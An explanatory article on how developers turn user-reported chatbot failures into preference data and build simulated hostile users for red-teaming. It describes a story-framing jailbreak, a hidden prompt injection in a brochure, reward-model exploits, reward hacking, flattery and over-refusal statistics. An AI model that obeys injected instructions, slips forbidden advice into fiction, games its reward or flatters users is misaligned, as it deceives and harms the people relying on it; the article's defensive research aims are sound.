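# Training language models on the failures users find: reported prompts as preference data and as material for simulated bad users

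## Failure prompts and how chatbots are trained

Companies keep training their chatbots after release, partly on material from users. A *failure prompt* is a user's message or conversation that led a model to misbehave, whether or not the user meant it to. Developers collect these prompts from report buttons, social media screenshots and testers, then train later versions on them, hoping to prevent the same failures. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have disputed how well this works and what risks it creates.

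In an invented example, a bank gives its customers a chatbot whose one firm rule is that it must not tell anyone which investment to buy. A customer asks which of two funds to choose, and the chatbot declines to answer. She then asks for a short story in which an adviser tells a client which of the two funds to choose. The chatbot writes the story, and the adviser names a fund. The customer presses the report button.

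If the customer reported honestly, the developer now has a prompt that made the model fail, which is useful because perhaps nobody on the staff had thought of the story. But the report doesn't include the right answer. Somebody has to decide whether the chatbot should have declined to write the story or written it with made-up funds, and the model will learn whatever they decide. One report also doesn't show whether the trick works half the time or once in a thousand tries, because chatbots pick their words partly at random. OpenAI (2022) warned in its launch post for ChatGPT that the model was sensitive to small changes of phrasing and to repeated attempts at the same prompt.

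### Three kinds of failure prompt

The bank's customer wrote a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get help that the model had been trained to refuse. The chatbot recognised the question when it was asked plainly but missed it inside a story. The correction is to train the chatbot to recognise the request even when it is disguised, and then to decline or offer a harmless version.

Another customer might upload a brochure for a fund and ask for a summary, not knowing that whoever made it has hidden a line telling any chatbot to recommend the fund. This is a *prompt injection*, text that tries to make a model follow instructions from someone not entitled to give them. The customer has done nothing wrong, so refusing to read the brochure would fail him, as would obeying the hidden line. Training should instead reward an accurate summary that ignores the line. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*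 (2025) links the problem to products that browse the web and act on a user's behalf, and so take in text from strangers. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) explains that instructions and data reach the model in a single stream with no hard barrier between them, so the model has to tell them apart by learned rules of thumb. When OpenAI launched an agent that can use a web browser, its security chief described training that rewards the model "for ignoring malicious instructions", but still called prompt injection an "unsolved security problem", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

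People in the field use "injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. The survey also classifies a user's typed instruction to override the operator's as injection. It distinguishes the two terms by aim, with injection meant to take over the system's task and jailbreaking meant to extract forbidden content. A single conversation can involve both. A developer sorting reports has to read them rather than rely on the reporter's label.

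The third kind of failure involves no attack. A customer asks the chatbot to cancel a standing payment, and it says the payment is cancelled when the cancellation has failed. Or he shows it a savings plan with a mistake in the sums, and it warmly praises his foresight. These are ordinary requests that went wrong, and teaching the model to refuse them would make it worse. It needs to learn to give a true answer, so somebody has to find out what the truth was. OpenAI's reasons why made-up answers were hard to fix included the lack of a source of truth in reinforcement learning, and the fact that training the model to be more cautious led it to decline questions it could answer correctly. The same post asked users especially for reports of harm in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions". Such reports are less likely to catch flattery, because a customer who enjoyed the praise has little reason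 to report it.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers cannot make these corrections by editing a line of code. A chatbot starts as a language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of internet text to predict the next word. OpenAI wrote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, its 2020 model, could produce false or toxic text partly because it was trained to predict internet text rather than to help users safely. OpenAI's remedy, which other developers have widely adopted, was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to produce answers that score well by a measure learned from human judgements.

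The process starts with a prompt, such as the request for a story about the adviser. The developer runs the model on it several times to get several answers. A person then ranks them, perhaps putting a story with made-up funds above one that names a real fund. Records of such judgements are *preference data*. They can also take the form of a mark that a single answer was good or bad, which is closer to what a report button yields. A second model, the *reward model*, learns from the preference data to score answers. It does this in place of a person because training produces far more answers than anyone could read. Training then adjusts the chatbot, a little at a time, so that its answers score higher.

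OpenAI first put both InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and ChatGPT itself through a simpler stage of training, in which they learned to imitate good answers written by people. InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, and paid labellers judged the answers, so users' messages were training material well before anyone spoke of collecting jailbreaks. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. OpenAI acknowledged that a model that is better at following instructions may also be better at following harmful ones. Getting it to refuse those reliably was an open research problem in January 2022.

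The model learns what the judges reward, and that can include things nobody planned. A well-known example is the phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI". Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that nobody had put it in explicitly; human raters ranked such lines highly. Much of ChatGPT's habit of refusing came about in the same way. OpenAI also attributed its long-windedness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. Flattery could arise in the same way if the people who judge the answers like being praised. To learn from a failure prompt, the model also needs a judgement of its answers, and that judgement can be wrong.

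### Adversarial training and how to measure it

Ordinary RLHF does little to select its prompts. Few of the bank's customers will ever ask for a story about a financial adviser, so the model gets little training on such requests. In *adversarial training*, the developer trains the model on inputs chosen because they make it fail. To find out whether this has helped, the developer needs to measure at least the model's resistance to jailbreaks and its usefulness, because a model that refused every request would resist all jailbreaks but be useless.

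The usual measure of weakness is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which an attack produces the misbehaviour. Those two ways of counting can give very different numbers. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most published rates count how many harmful requests on a list the attack worked for. If the attacker gets K tries at each request and needs only one success, a request that succeeds with probability p on a single try succeeds overall with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. One research team did sample 392 answers per request for its own jailbreak method, which scored 89%, but it allowed the rival method only one final answer per request and reported 31%.

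Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to a version of Meta's Llama 2 with the randomness turned up, and sampled 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as a successful attack for 83% of the requests. Earlier researchers, using a somewhat different judge and a single answer per request, had reported 31% for the same model. Both figures are valid, but the lower one is closer to what a casual user would see and the higher one to what a patient attacker could get. A developer comparing a model before and after a change therefore has to keep the number of tries fixed.

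Judging the answers also causes problems. Some of those 160 requests were harmless on any sensible reading (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so a model that answered them broke no rule. The judge, usually another language model, also makes mistakes that vary with the system being tested. In a worked example, two systems that each actually fail half the time are scored as failing 60% and 46% of the time, only because the judge errs differently on each.

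The second measurement is of *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example "Where can I shoot a good photo?" Safety training causes this problem. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals, and the model learns whatever cues in the wording predict a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of those cues are harmless, and that the model then also refuses harmless requests that contain them. If the bank's chatbot were corrected carelessly, for example, it might refuse to write any story that involves money.

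How often chatbots refuse harmless prompts varies widely by model. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose parameters anyone can download and found refusal rates on harmless prompts from 0.26% to 40.70%. Across the 21 models, these rates were almost uncorrelated with compliance with harmful prompts (r = −0.03), so models that refused more harmless prompts did not tend to be safer.

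| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The Qwen model shows that a developer can get both numbers low, at least on this benchmark. But the comparison is between finished models from different companies, so it doesn't show what happens to a single model when its developer trains it harder on failures. The form of the correction seems to matter in that training. Kim and Kim split the refusals used in training into a stock phrase and a reason, and found that training on the reasons alone reduced false refusals while keeping safety at a comparable level.

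### ChatGPT and the dispute over its jailbreaks

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and users broke its safeguards within a day. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI systems, lists this as *Incident 420* under the date of the release. The entry collects 11 posts and press articles about users who easily got past the filters, often by giving the chatbot a persona to play.

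Critics took this as proof that the makers could not control what they had made. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten made the fullest case. It argued that OpenAI had tried hard, with some of the best people and techniques available, yet "the world's leading AI companies cannot control their AIs". The essay granted that OpenAI was probably using the public as free labour to find failure prompts, and that training on thousands of them would help, but it questioned how far this could go. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that had tried to train a story-writing model not to produce violent scenes, had needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. Another 6,000 might halve it again, and the rate might never reach zero. Fixing one fault could also worsen another, since a model punished for unhelpful answers may start making things up. The essay considered these remaining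 failures tolerable in a chatbot but unacceptable in any system where one failure would be a disaster.

Some people on AI safety forums said that OpenAI had nobody imaginative enough to break its own product. Others replied that the jailbreaks had done no identifiable damage and had given OpenAI data for fixing many of the vulnerabilities.

The evidence favors the defenders' view that OpenAI was not caught unawares. The launch post warned that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and it invited feedback, with a contest offering up to $500 in credits. A few months later, four of the people behind ChatGPT told Heaven that staff and outside groups had tried to break the model before release, and that they had known jailbreaking was possible. This doesn't show that OpenAI planned to collect jailbreaks. In the same interviews, the team was astonished by the number of users,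 and problems it already knew about had suddenly become urgent. The evidence also doesn't address the critics' larger point, which was about what the data could achieve once OpenAI had it.

By March 2023 Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, had told Heaven, "When we find jailbreaks, we add them to our training and testing data." The company had also used another chatbot to generate text meant to push ChatGPT into breaking its rules, and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Leike expected this to make jailbreaking a lot more difficult but was unsure whether the problem would ever go away entirely. Two months later, Fortune's *White House is working with hackers to jailbreak ChatGPT's safeguards* (2023) reported that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were arranging with the US government to let thousands of hackers test their models.

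OpenAI now regularly uses the attacking model in its work on prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, the company continuously trains new versions of its agents against its best automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently get through. In its account of hardening its Atlas browser, OpenAI reports finding new attack strategies internally before they appear in the wild, but it does not guarantee that new ones will stop emerging.

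A developer can therefore use failure prompts in two ways, separately or together. The first is to reward the assistant for behaving well on each prompt. The second is to use the prompts to build a *bad-user model*, a language model that plays a user trying to make the assistant misbehave, and then train the assistant on the attacks that model generates.

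## Turning a reported failure into a reward signal

The developer receives the bank customer's report as a record of one conversation, ending with the story in which the adviser names a fund. To train on it, the developer needs a prompt and a way to tell good answers from bad ones. The customer has supplied the prompt, and the judgement can come from another source, such as a paid labeller or a language model that applies written rules.

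### Collecting failures

Some reports give the developer more information than others. A rating button records a thumbs-down and the conversation around it, often without a reason. A written report also includes the user's explanation of what went wrong. A bounty submission, for which the developer pays, should include the steps for repeating the failure. But the person submitting it was looking for failures, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users run into the problem.

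The developer can also search for unreported failures in *production traffic*, the conversations users have with a deployed model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, and then to judge whether ChatGPT caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The fault would have been hard to spot before the user ran the code and complained.

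The judges also found faults that users did not seem to notice, which a report button cannot catch. The method can still miss flattery, because a customer who enjoys it shows no worsening mood. Sheahan describes using the findings to identify gaps in the rules and direct safety work, so they affect training less directly than a report that becomes a training example.

### Permission and personal details

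A developer needs permission to train on a conversation, and rating an answer can count as giving it. Under OpenAI's policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on individual ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including earlier messages.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar rule. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that the company did not train on customers' data by default, but could do so with permission, such as when someone clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, it now also trains on the chats of consumers who allow it. When a user rates an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It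 may also use conversations it has flagged for safety review, but for the narrower purpose of getting better at detecting and stopping breaches of its usage policy, which includes training models for its safeguards team. A flagged jailbreak may therefore be used to train a detector but not the chatbot.

The bank's customer is in a different position because the bank is a business client of the developer. OpenAI does not train on business clients' data unless they opt in. Even in the Playground, OpenAI's page for trying out its models, people in an organisation see a thumbs-down button only if OpenAI's feedback-sharing setting is switched on. When the customer presses the button in the bank's app, her report may reach only the bank.

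The developer next deals with any personal details in the prompt. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information in its training data, and Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. But separating the ID leaves the text unchanged, including any name or account balance the customer typed. The developer can replace these with invented ones, but then has to check that the edited prompt still makes the model fail, because a detail that looked incidental may have helped cause the failure.

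Privacy rules can also remove the cause of a failure from the report. Anthropic's feedback data leaves out the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless someone copied it into the chat. If a prompt injection hidden in a connected file caused the failure, the report lacks the injected text, and the developer has to write a substitute.

### Reproducing and sorting

The developer now runs the prompt many times on the current model, because the model that failed may not be the one in training. For example, OpenAI reported in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, that it had not trained the model on people's interactions with it, but had used interactions with its products, such as ChatGPT. Presumably this is because the public had not yet used the new model. Any user conversations it learned from were therefore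 with earlier models, and some of their failures may no longer occur.

Suppose the bank's prompt fails 5 times out of 20, a failure rate of roughly 25%. If it fails 0 times out of 20, the developer can't conclude that the problem is gone, because a prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass all 20 tries more than a third of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

Successful jailbreaks spread, so user reports can contain many near-copies of the same prompt. If a thousand customers paste in the same story request and the developer trains on all thousand, the model will get most of its practice on one trick. Near-copies can also make test results misleading. If one copy is in the training set and a lightly reworded copy is in the test set, the model can pass the test by having learned that one prompt. It is safer to group near-copies, keep a few from each group, and put each group entirely in either the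 training set or the test set.

The way a request is classified then determines which behaviour earns a reward. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents (models that act through software tools), compares several methods, one of which is a simple example. For a benign request, the model earns its reward by using a tool and completing the task. For a sensitive request, every tool it uses must also be on a safe list. For a harmful request, it earns the reward only by refusing and using no tools.

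A rule like this also trains the model on filing errors. If someone files the customer's request for a story under "harmful", a story with made-up funds gets no reward and a flat refusal gets full reward. The model will learn to refuse harmless stories, and no later step will correct this, because they all rely on the label.

### A better answer and a judgement

A labeller might write the better answer, a story with made-up funds, or pick it from several of the model's answers. A second language model might instead rewrite the bad story to follow the bank's rule.

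The developer can't rely on the customer's rating to decide which answer is better. If she had pressed thumbs-down one step earlier, when the chatbot declined to choose a fund, she would have been rejecting an answer that followed the bank's rule. The developer should then keep her prompt and record the refusal as the *good* answer. The two thumbs-downs look the same in the data, but the developer should draw opposite lessons from them. Using ratings directly as a reward risks teaching the model to please users, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. It could also let people distort the training by submitting false ratings.

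### Learning from a pair of answers

With a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt, the developer can train the reward model. It gives each answer a score, r_good and r_bad, and training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_good − r_bad)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−x), turns the gap between the scores into a probability that a judge would prefer the good answer. The loss is large when the reward model gives that preference a low probability. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the conventional method and traces it to a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry.

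| r_good − r_bad | Probability given to the right preference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| +2 | 88% | 0.13 |

In the first row, the reward model wrongly scores the story that names a real fund one point above the story with made-up funds. The loss is 1.31, which produces a large update. In the last row, the model correctly scores the story with made-up funds two points higher, so training on this pair changes the model little. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to both would not change it.

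The chatbot is then trained to produce answers that this reward model scores highly. The usual objective also subtracts a penalty based on how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started. Without that penalty, the chatbot could learn to produce strange text that happens to score well.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same pair with no separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the chatbot from before training. For each story, it divides the chatbot's current probability of writing that story by the frozen copy's probability, and the logarithm of this ratio replaces the score in the formula above. Reducing the loss shifts the chatbot's probabilities towards the story with made-up funds and away from the other one. DPO is simpler than reinforcement learning and takes less computation, but it trains the chatbot only on the two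 stored stories, and as the chatbot changes it may start making mistakes that neither story contains.

*Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO) trains on single answers instead of pairs. Each example is a prompt, one answer and a label of good or bad, which is what a rating button produces once somebody has checked the rating. Training makes an answer labeled good more likely than it was under the frozen copy, and an answer labeled bad less likely. In both cases, the training signal weakens once the answer's probability has moved far enough.

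So the customer's report could go into KTO almost unchanged, with the story marked bad. But a bad label doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Making that story less likely could make a flat refusal more likely, or a story that recommends the other fund. The developer would also want some answers to similar prompts marked good.

### Learning with no stored answer

Reinforcement learning can use the prompt even if nobody has written a good answer, as long as a judge can recognise one. For the bank, the judge might pass any answer that tells the story without recommending a real fund.

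Suppose the chatbot writes eight answers to the customer's prompt. Six pass and get a reward of 1. Two name a real fund and get 0. The average reward is 0.75. The *advantage* of each answer is its reward minus that average, so it is +0.25 for each answer that passed and −0.75 for each that failed. Training makes the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Each failure has three times the weight of each success because failures are rarer here. Some methods also rescale the advantages, or compare each answer with the average of the other seven, but the principle is the same.

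If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, each answer's score equals the group average (1 or 0), so every advantage is zero. A method that compares answers within the group then gets no training signal from that prompt.

If the failure rate measured in the reproduction step is 25%, about one in ten groups of eight answers will contain no failure. At 1%, about 92 in a hundred will contain none (0.99^8 ≈ 0.92). As the chatbot improves on a reported prompt, the prompt therefore provides less training signal, even though an attacker who keeps trying could still cause the failure. The developer can respond by sampling more answers or looking for harder versions of the prompt. A chatbot that always fails needs to imitate some examples of good answers before it can produce anything to reward.

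One advantage of this approach over DPO is that it corrects the mistakes the chatbot is making now. But it depends more on the judge, because the chatbot will drift towards anything the judge overrates.

### When the reward model is at fault

A reported failure can therefore have two different causes, and the developer can often tell them apart by scoring the good and bad answers with the reward model. Suppose the gap between the scores is +2, as in the last row of the table. The reward model already ranks the story with the real fund lower, but the chatbot wrote it anyway, perhaps because it was trained on few such requests. More training on such prompts should help.

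If the gap is −1, more training against the reward model would make the failure worse, because answers that name the fund get the higher score. The developer has to correct the reward model first, by adding the pair to its preference data and retraining it. One pair is weak evidence for either conclusion, so it helps to score several answers and try several wordings of the prompt.

Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and the Georgia Institute of Technology showed that even leading reward models make such errors, and that a program can find them. They trained a language model to answer ordinary prompts with responses that deserved a low score but got a high one from a target reward model. They had no direct measure of an answer's true quality, so they used a second reward model to estimate it. The attacking model got the highest reward when the target scored its answer above the average for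 ordinary answers and the second model scored it very low.

An attack counted as a success if the target preferred the attacker's answer to an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Human judges rated 50 samples for each attack method. Two language models also served as judges, and the last column shows the figures for one of them, Llama 405B.

| Reward model under attack | Example of what it overrated | Success, human judges | Success, Llama 405B as judge |
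|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answers that repeated the prompt | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Text without punctuation | 79% | 82% |

Simpler attacks, such as replacing words with synonyms, succeeded in no more than 24% of cases by the human count. The middle row shows the risk of using a language model as the judge. People labeled four out of five attacks as successful, but Llama 405B labeled only about a quarter that way, possibly because the same answers misled it too.

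The researchers then turned the attacks into preference data. In each pair, an ordinary answer counted as good and the attacker's answer as bad, so no person had to label anything. They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked that model. After two rounds of this process, the attack stopped working.

The corrected reward models mainly made training more stable. With an ordinary reward model, a chatbot improves for a while and then gets worse because of *reward hacking*, in which it finds ways to raise its score without improving its answers. With the corrected reward models, chatbots kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many training steps. Their peak quality in a simulated test was only slightly higher, and so was the reward model's score on a standard benchmark (84.0 against 83.3). Using many more than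 1,000 attack pairs made the chatbots worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The full procedure took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

For a developer with many user reports, the most relevant limitation is that the attacker finds only errors on which the two reward models disagree. If both models have learned from similar labellers to overrate flattery, the search will miss it. A report from a user annoyed by the flattery doesn't depend on a second reward model, so it could catch the error. This is a reason to combine the search with user reports, but Bukharin and colleagues worked with general questions and machine-made attacks and did not test pairs built from users' reports.

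### GPT-4 and written rubrics

OpenAI dealt with both kinds of fault when it trained GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), after ordinary RLHF the model still sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and it also refused innocent requests. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early version replied that it could not help people obtain harmful products. OpenAI attributed such faults partly to labelling instructions that had not covered enough cases.

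OpenAI began its remedy by collecting prompts. Most came from production traffic, with users' consent, and the rest from hired testers, language models and existing datasets. OpenAI's models and human reviewers sorted the prompts into content categories. OpenAI used the prompts from users' conversations but did not rely on users to say whether the answers were good.

GPT-4 itself made that judgement, working as a classifier. OpenAI gave it the chatbot's response, sometimes with the prompt, and a human-written multiple-choice rubric. In a simplified version, the options were a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in a poor style (evasive or rambling, for instance), a response with forbidden content, and a safe response that was not a refusal. OpenAI rewarded the chatbot for refusing prompts that asked for something harmful and for not refusing prompts known to be safe. After training, GPT-4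 answered the question about cigarettes with a health warning and a list of places to look.

This extra reward was used alongside the ordinary reward model, and the two sometimes conflicted. OpenAI rewrote some of the conflicting preference data, which partly repairs the reward model. It also worked around the reward model's unwanted preferences by calculating how much weight the rubric needed to override them. If the two rewards are added together, and the reward model puts the bank's bad story one point ahead, the rubric has to be worth more than one point to reverse the order.

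Before reinforcement learning began, OpenAI also showed the model examples of the refusal style it wanted, so that the model would produce some refusals the rubric could reward. It also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that were as similar as possible, then used the rubrics to check that GPT-4 did not refuse them. For the bank, the harmless version might ask for a story in which the adviser explains a fund's fees. Given both requests, the model can't rely on a harmless cue such as the adviser to tell them apart, and has to find the actual difference.

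OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed policy 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. It credited all the methods together, so the figures don't show how much the users' prompts or the rubrics contributed. Labellers also tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI trained on the resulting rankings. This made the model more robust but did not fully solve jailbreaks.

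A follow-up, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), divided prompts more finely into three groups. Its internal test had 588 prompts the model should answer, 565 it should refuse outright and 185 that call for a softer refusal.

Rewarding the model for answering safe requests has not eliminated over-refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 avoided unsafe answers on 99% of a set of prompts that combined text and images, but answered only 31% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's o1 model scored 96% on both measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

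### What developers disclose about using reports

OpenAI's recent system cards describe testing models on difficult user conversations in more detail than training on them. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra both include tests called Production Benchmarks, which OpenAI introduced because models were scoring almost perfectly on its older tests. OpenAI modelled the new tests on challenging examples from production data and built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. For GPT-6 Astra, it also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses had not returned.

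A failure used as a test has to stay out of the training data, or the test loses its value. Collecting failures as tests also doesn't ensure that the next model will handle them better. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than both of its predecessors on forbidden sexual content in the Production Benchmarks.

OpenAI discloses less about training itself. It states that GPT-5.3 Instant's training data included information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and it confirms in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product. It doesn't give the number of user conversations in either document, or separate the ones users reported as failures from the rest. Outsiders can therefore tell that a thumbs-down may lead to training, but not how often it does or whether the model learned what the user intended.

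## Building a model that plays the bad user

A reported prompt becomes less useful for training as the chatbot learns to handle it, and it contains only one person's wording of one trick. The bank's developer could wait for more reports or build a bad-user model to write new attacks on demand. This model plays a hostile user with a goal, such as getting the chatbot to recommend a fund. It writes a message, reads the reply and tries again. Researchers usually call it an attacker or a red-teaming model, after the practice of attacking one's own system to find its faults.

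### Hostile users and realistic users

Developers also simulate ordinary customers, to see how a chatbot copes with people who mention half of what they want, make typos and leave without warning. These simulated users can make a chatbot fail even though they aren't designed to. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM-8B, a model trained to write as real users do. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and maths problems when a polite, well-organised assistant model played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM-8B explained the problems in the roundabout way that people do.

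Some researchers use "adversarial" for a contest between a user simulator and a detector, which doesn't involve attacking the assistant. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) built simulated users for Ash, a mental health support chatbot. They trained a model to imitate real users' messages, then trained a detector to tell simulated sessions from real ones. They picked out the two messages in a session that most revealed it as simulated, sampled eight alternatives, and used DPO to teach the simulator to prefer the ones the detector scored as more realistic. After three rounds, each with a new detector, staff who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked out the real one 55% of the time, down from 67%, where guessing would give 50%.

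Here the simulator is trained against the detector, and it gets no reward when the chatbot gives a bad answer. It plays some difficult users, but only because some real users are difficult. Zhu and colleagues found that general-purpose models that were only instructed to play users were too compliant, and chatbots showed fewer faults with them than with real people.

A realistic simulator is useful for estimating how often a chatbot fails. Across 14 chatbot configurations, the correlation between fault rates with simulated users and with real users rose from r = 0.53 to r = 0.82 after two rounds of this training. A bad-user model can't provide that estimate because it targets failures that most customers would never meet. But a realistic simulator of the bank's customers would rarely ask for a story about a financial adviser, so it would find that failure slowly.

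### Prompting, imitation and reinforcement learning

The three main ways to build a bad-user model are to instruct an existing model to attack, to train a model to imitate attackers, and to use reinforcement learning to reward a model for making the assistant fail. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) tested all three on the same chatbot. Both the chatbot and the attacker were versions of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker wrote opening questions, and a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The attack success rate was the share of questions that drew an offensive reply.

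For the simplest attacker, the researchers had Gopher continue a list of questions to ask someone, and sampled half a million. About 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444, made the chatbot fail. Putting some of these successful questions into the prompt as examples raised the success rate and kept the questions about as varied. Training the attacker to imitate its successful questions gave a similar rate with less variety. Reinforcement learning raised the rate above 40%, but 78% of the questions then contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible tended to work.

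Prompting is still common because it needs no training and the developer can change the goal by editing a sentence. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to play users in conversations of up to six turns. Each simulated user has a persona and an adversarial goal, both hidden from the assistant, and adapts to each reply. But a prompted attacker doesn't improve from one conversation to the next, so if the assistant learns to handle its usual approaches, someone has to write new instructions.

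### Learning from the user's side of a conversation

A chatbot in its early training learns to predict the assistant's next reply. Naous and colleagues trained a model to predict the user's next message instead. They used 384,336 conversations between real people and ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. GPT-4o summarised in general terms what each user wanted, and the new model learned to write the user's messages from that summary and the conversation so far. It also learned to produce a marker that ends the conversation after the assistant's last reply, so a conversation with four user messages gives five training examples.

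The researchers kept the summaries vague because a model with no summary can't be steered towards a task, while one given every detail just repeats them. They also got better results by starting from a model that had only learned to predict text than from one already trained as an assistant, since good assistants write tidier, more complete messages than many real users do.

To build a simulated bad user, a developer could train a model on conversations in which people attacked the chatbot. The model would learn how attackers write and what they try after a refusal. It would also copy their failed attempts, because it is trained to match what users wrote, whether or not the assistant misbehaved.

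Imitation also doesn't teach a model to finish its task, because the model learns only which message is likely to come next. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured this weakness in simulations of ordinary users. It found that 31% of UserLM-8B's messages conveyed nothing about its task, compared with 7% for real people, and that the model often left before stating everything the task required. An imitation attacker with the same habit might ask the bank's chatbot for a story, keep discussing the plot and never return to the funds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers only instructed to play a user, stuck to the task, but just 10% of its conversations passed for human.

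Gul and colleagues built a successor, UserLM-2.0, by starting with imitation and then adding reinforcement learning. The reward for a whole conversation was:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Coverage is the share of the task's details that the simulated user communicates, as judged by a language model. The judge has a full list of the details, but the simulated user gets a vaguer version, so the user can't score well by pasting in its instructions. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the user's messages as real and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the user leaves once it has fully explained the task and subtracts 0.2 if it leaves early. Quality multiplies everything else, and it is 0 if the user copies out the task, repeats its own messages or starts answering as if it were the assistant.

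The researchers retrained the detector every 25 steps. When they left it fixed, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing much longer messages in fewer turns, which looked nothing like real users' conversations.

Reinforcement learning with the retrained detector raised the share of valid conversations to 46.2%, from 27.8% after imitation alone. A valid conversation had to pass the quality check, end properly, cover at least 80% of the details and be classified as real by at least one of three detectors. Real conversations met these criteria 80.2% of the time. The improvement over imitation came mostly from the simulator staying on task. However, a detector trained specifically to detect this simulator gave its conversations an average 9% chance of being real, down from 25% before the reinforcement learning, so by the strictest measure the simulator had become easier to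 recognise.

UserLM-2.0 was trained on the non-toxic part of WildChat and simulates users who want help with ordinary tasks. But the same recipe can produce a hostile user if the reward for explaining a task is replaced with one for making the assistant misbehave.

### The attacker's reward

A simple version of that reward is:

reward = V × (S + λD)

S, for success, is 1 if the assistant misbehaved and 0 if it didn't. D measures how different the attack is from earlier ones, from 0 for an exact copy to 1. The weight λ sets how much D counts relative to S. V is 1 if the attack followed the rules of the exercise and 0 if it broke them. Some developers multiply S and D instead of adding them. The table shows both versions for four invented attacks on the bank's chatbot, with λ at 0.5.

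| Attack | V | S | D | V × (S + 0.5D) | V × S × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, but nearly copies an earlier attack | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.05 | 0.1 |
| Works and is new | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 0.8 |
| Fails, but is new | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Works by breaking the rules | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

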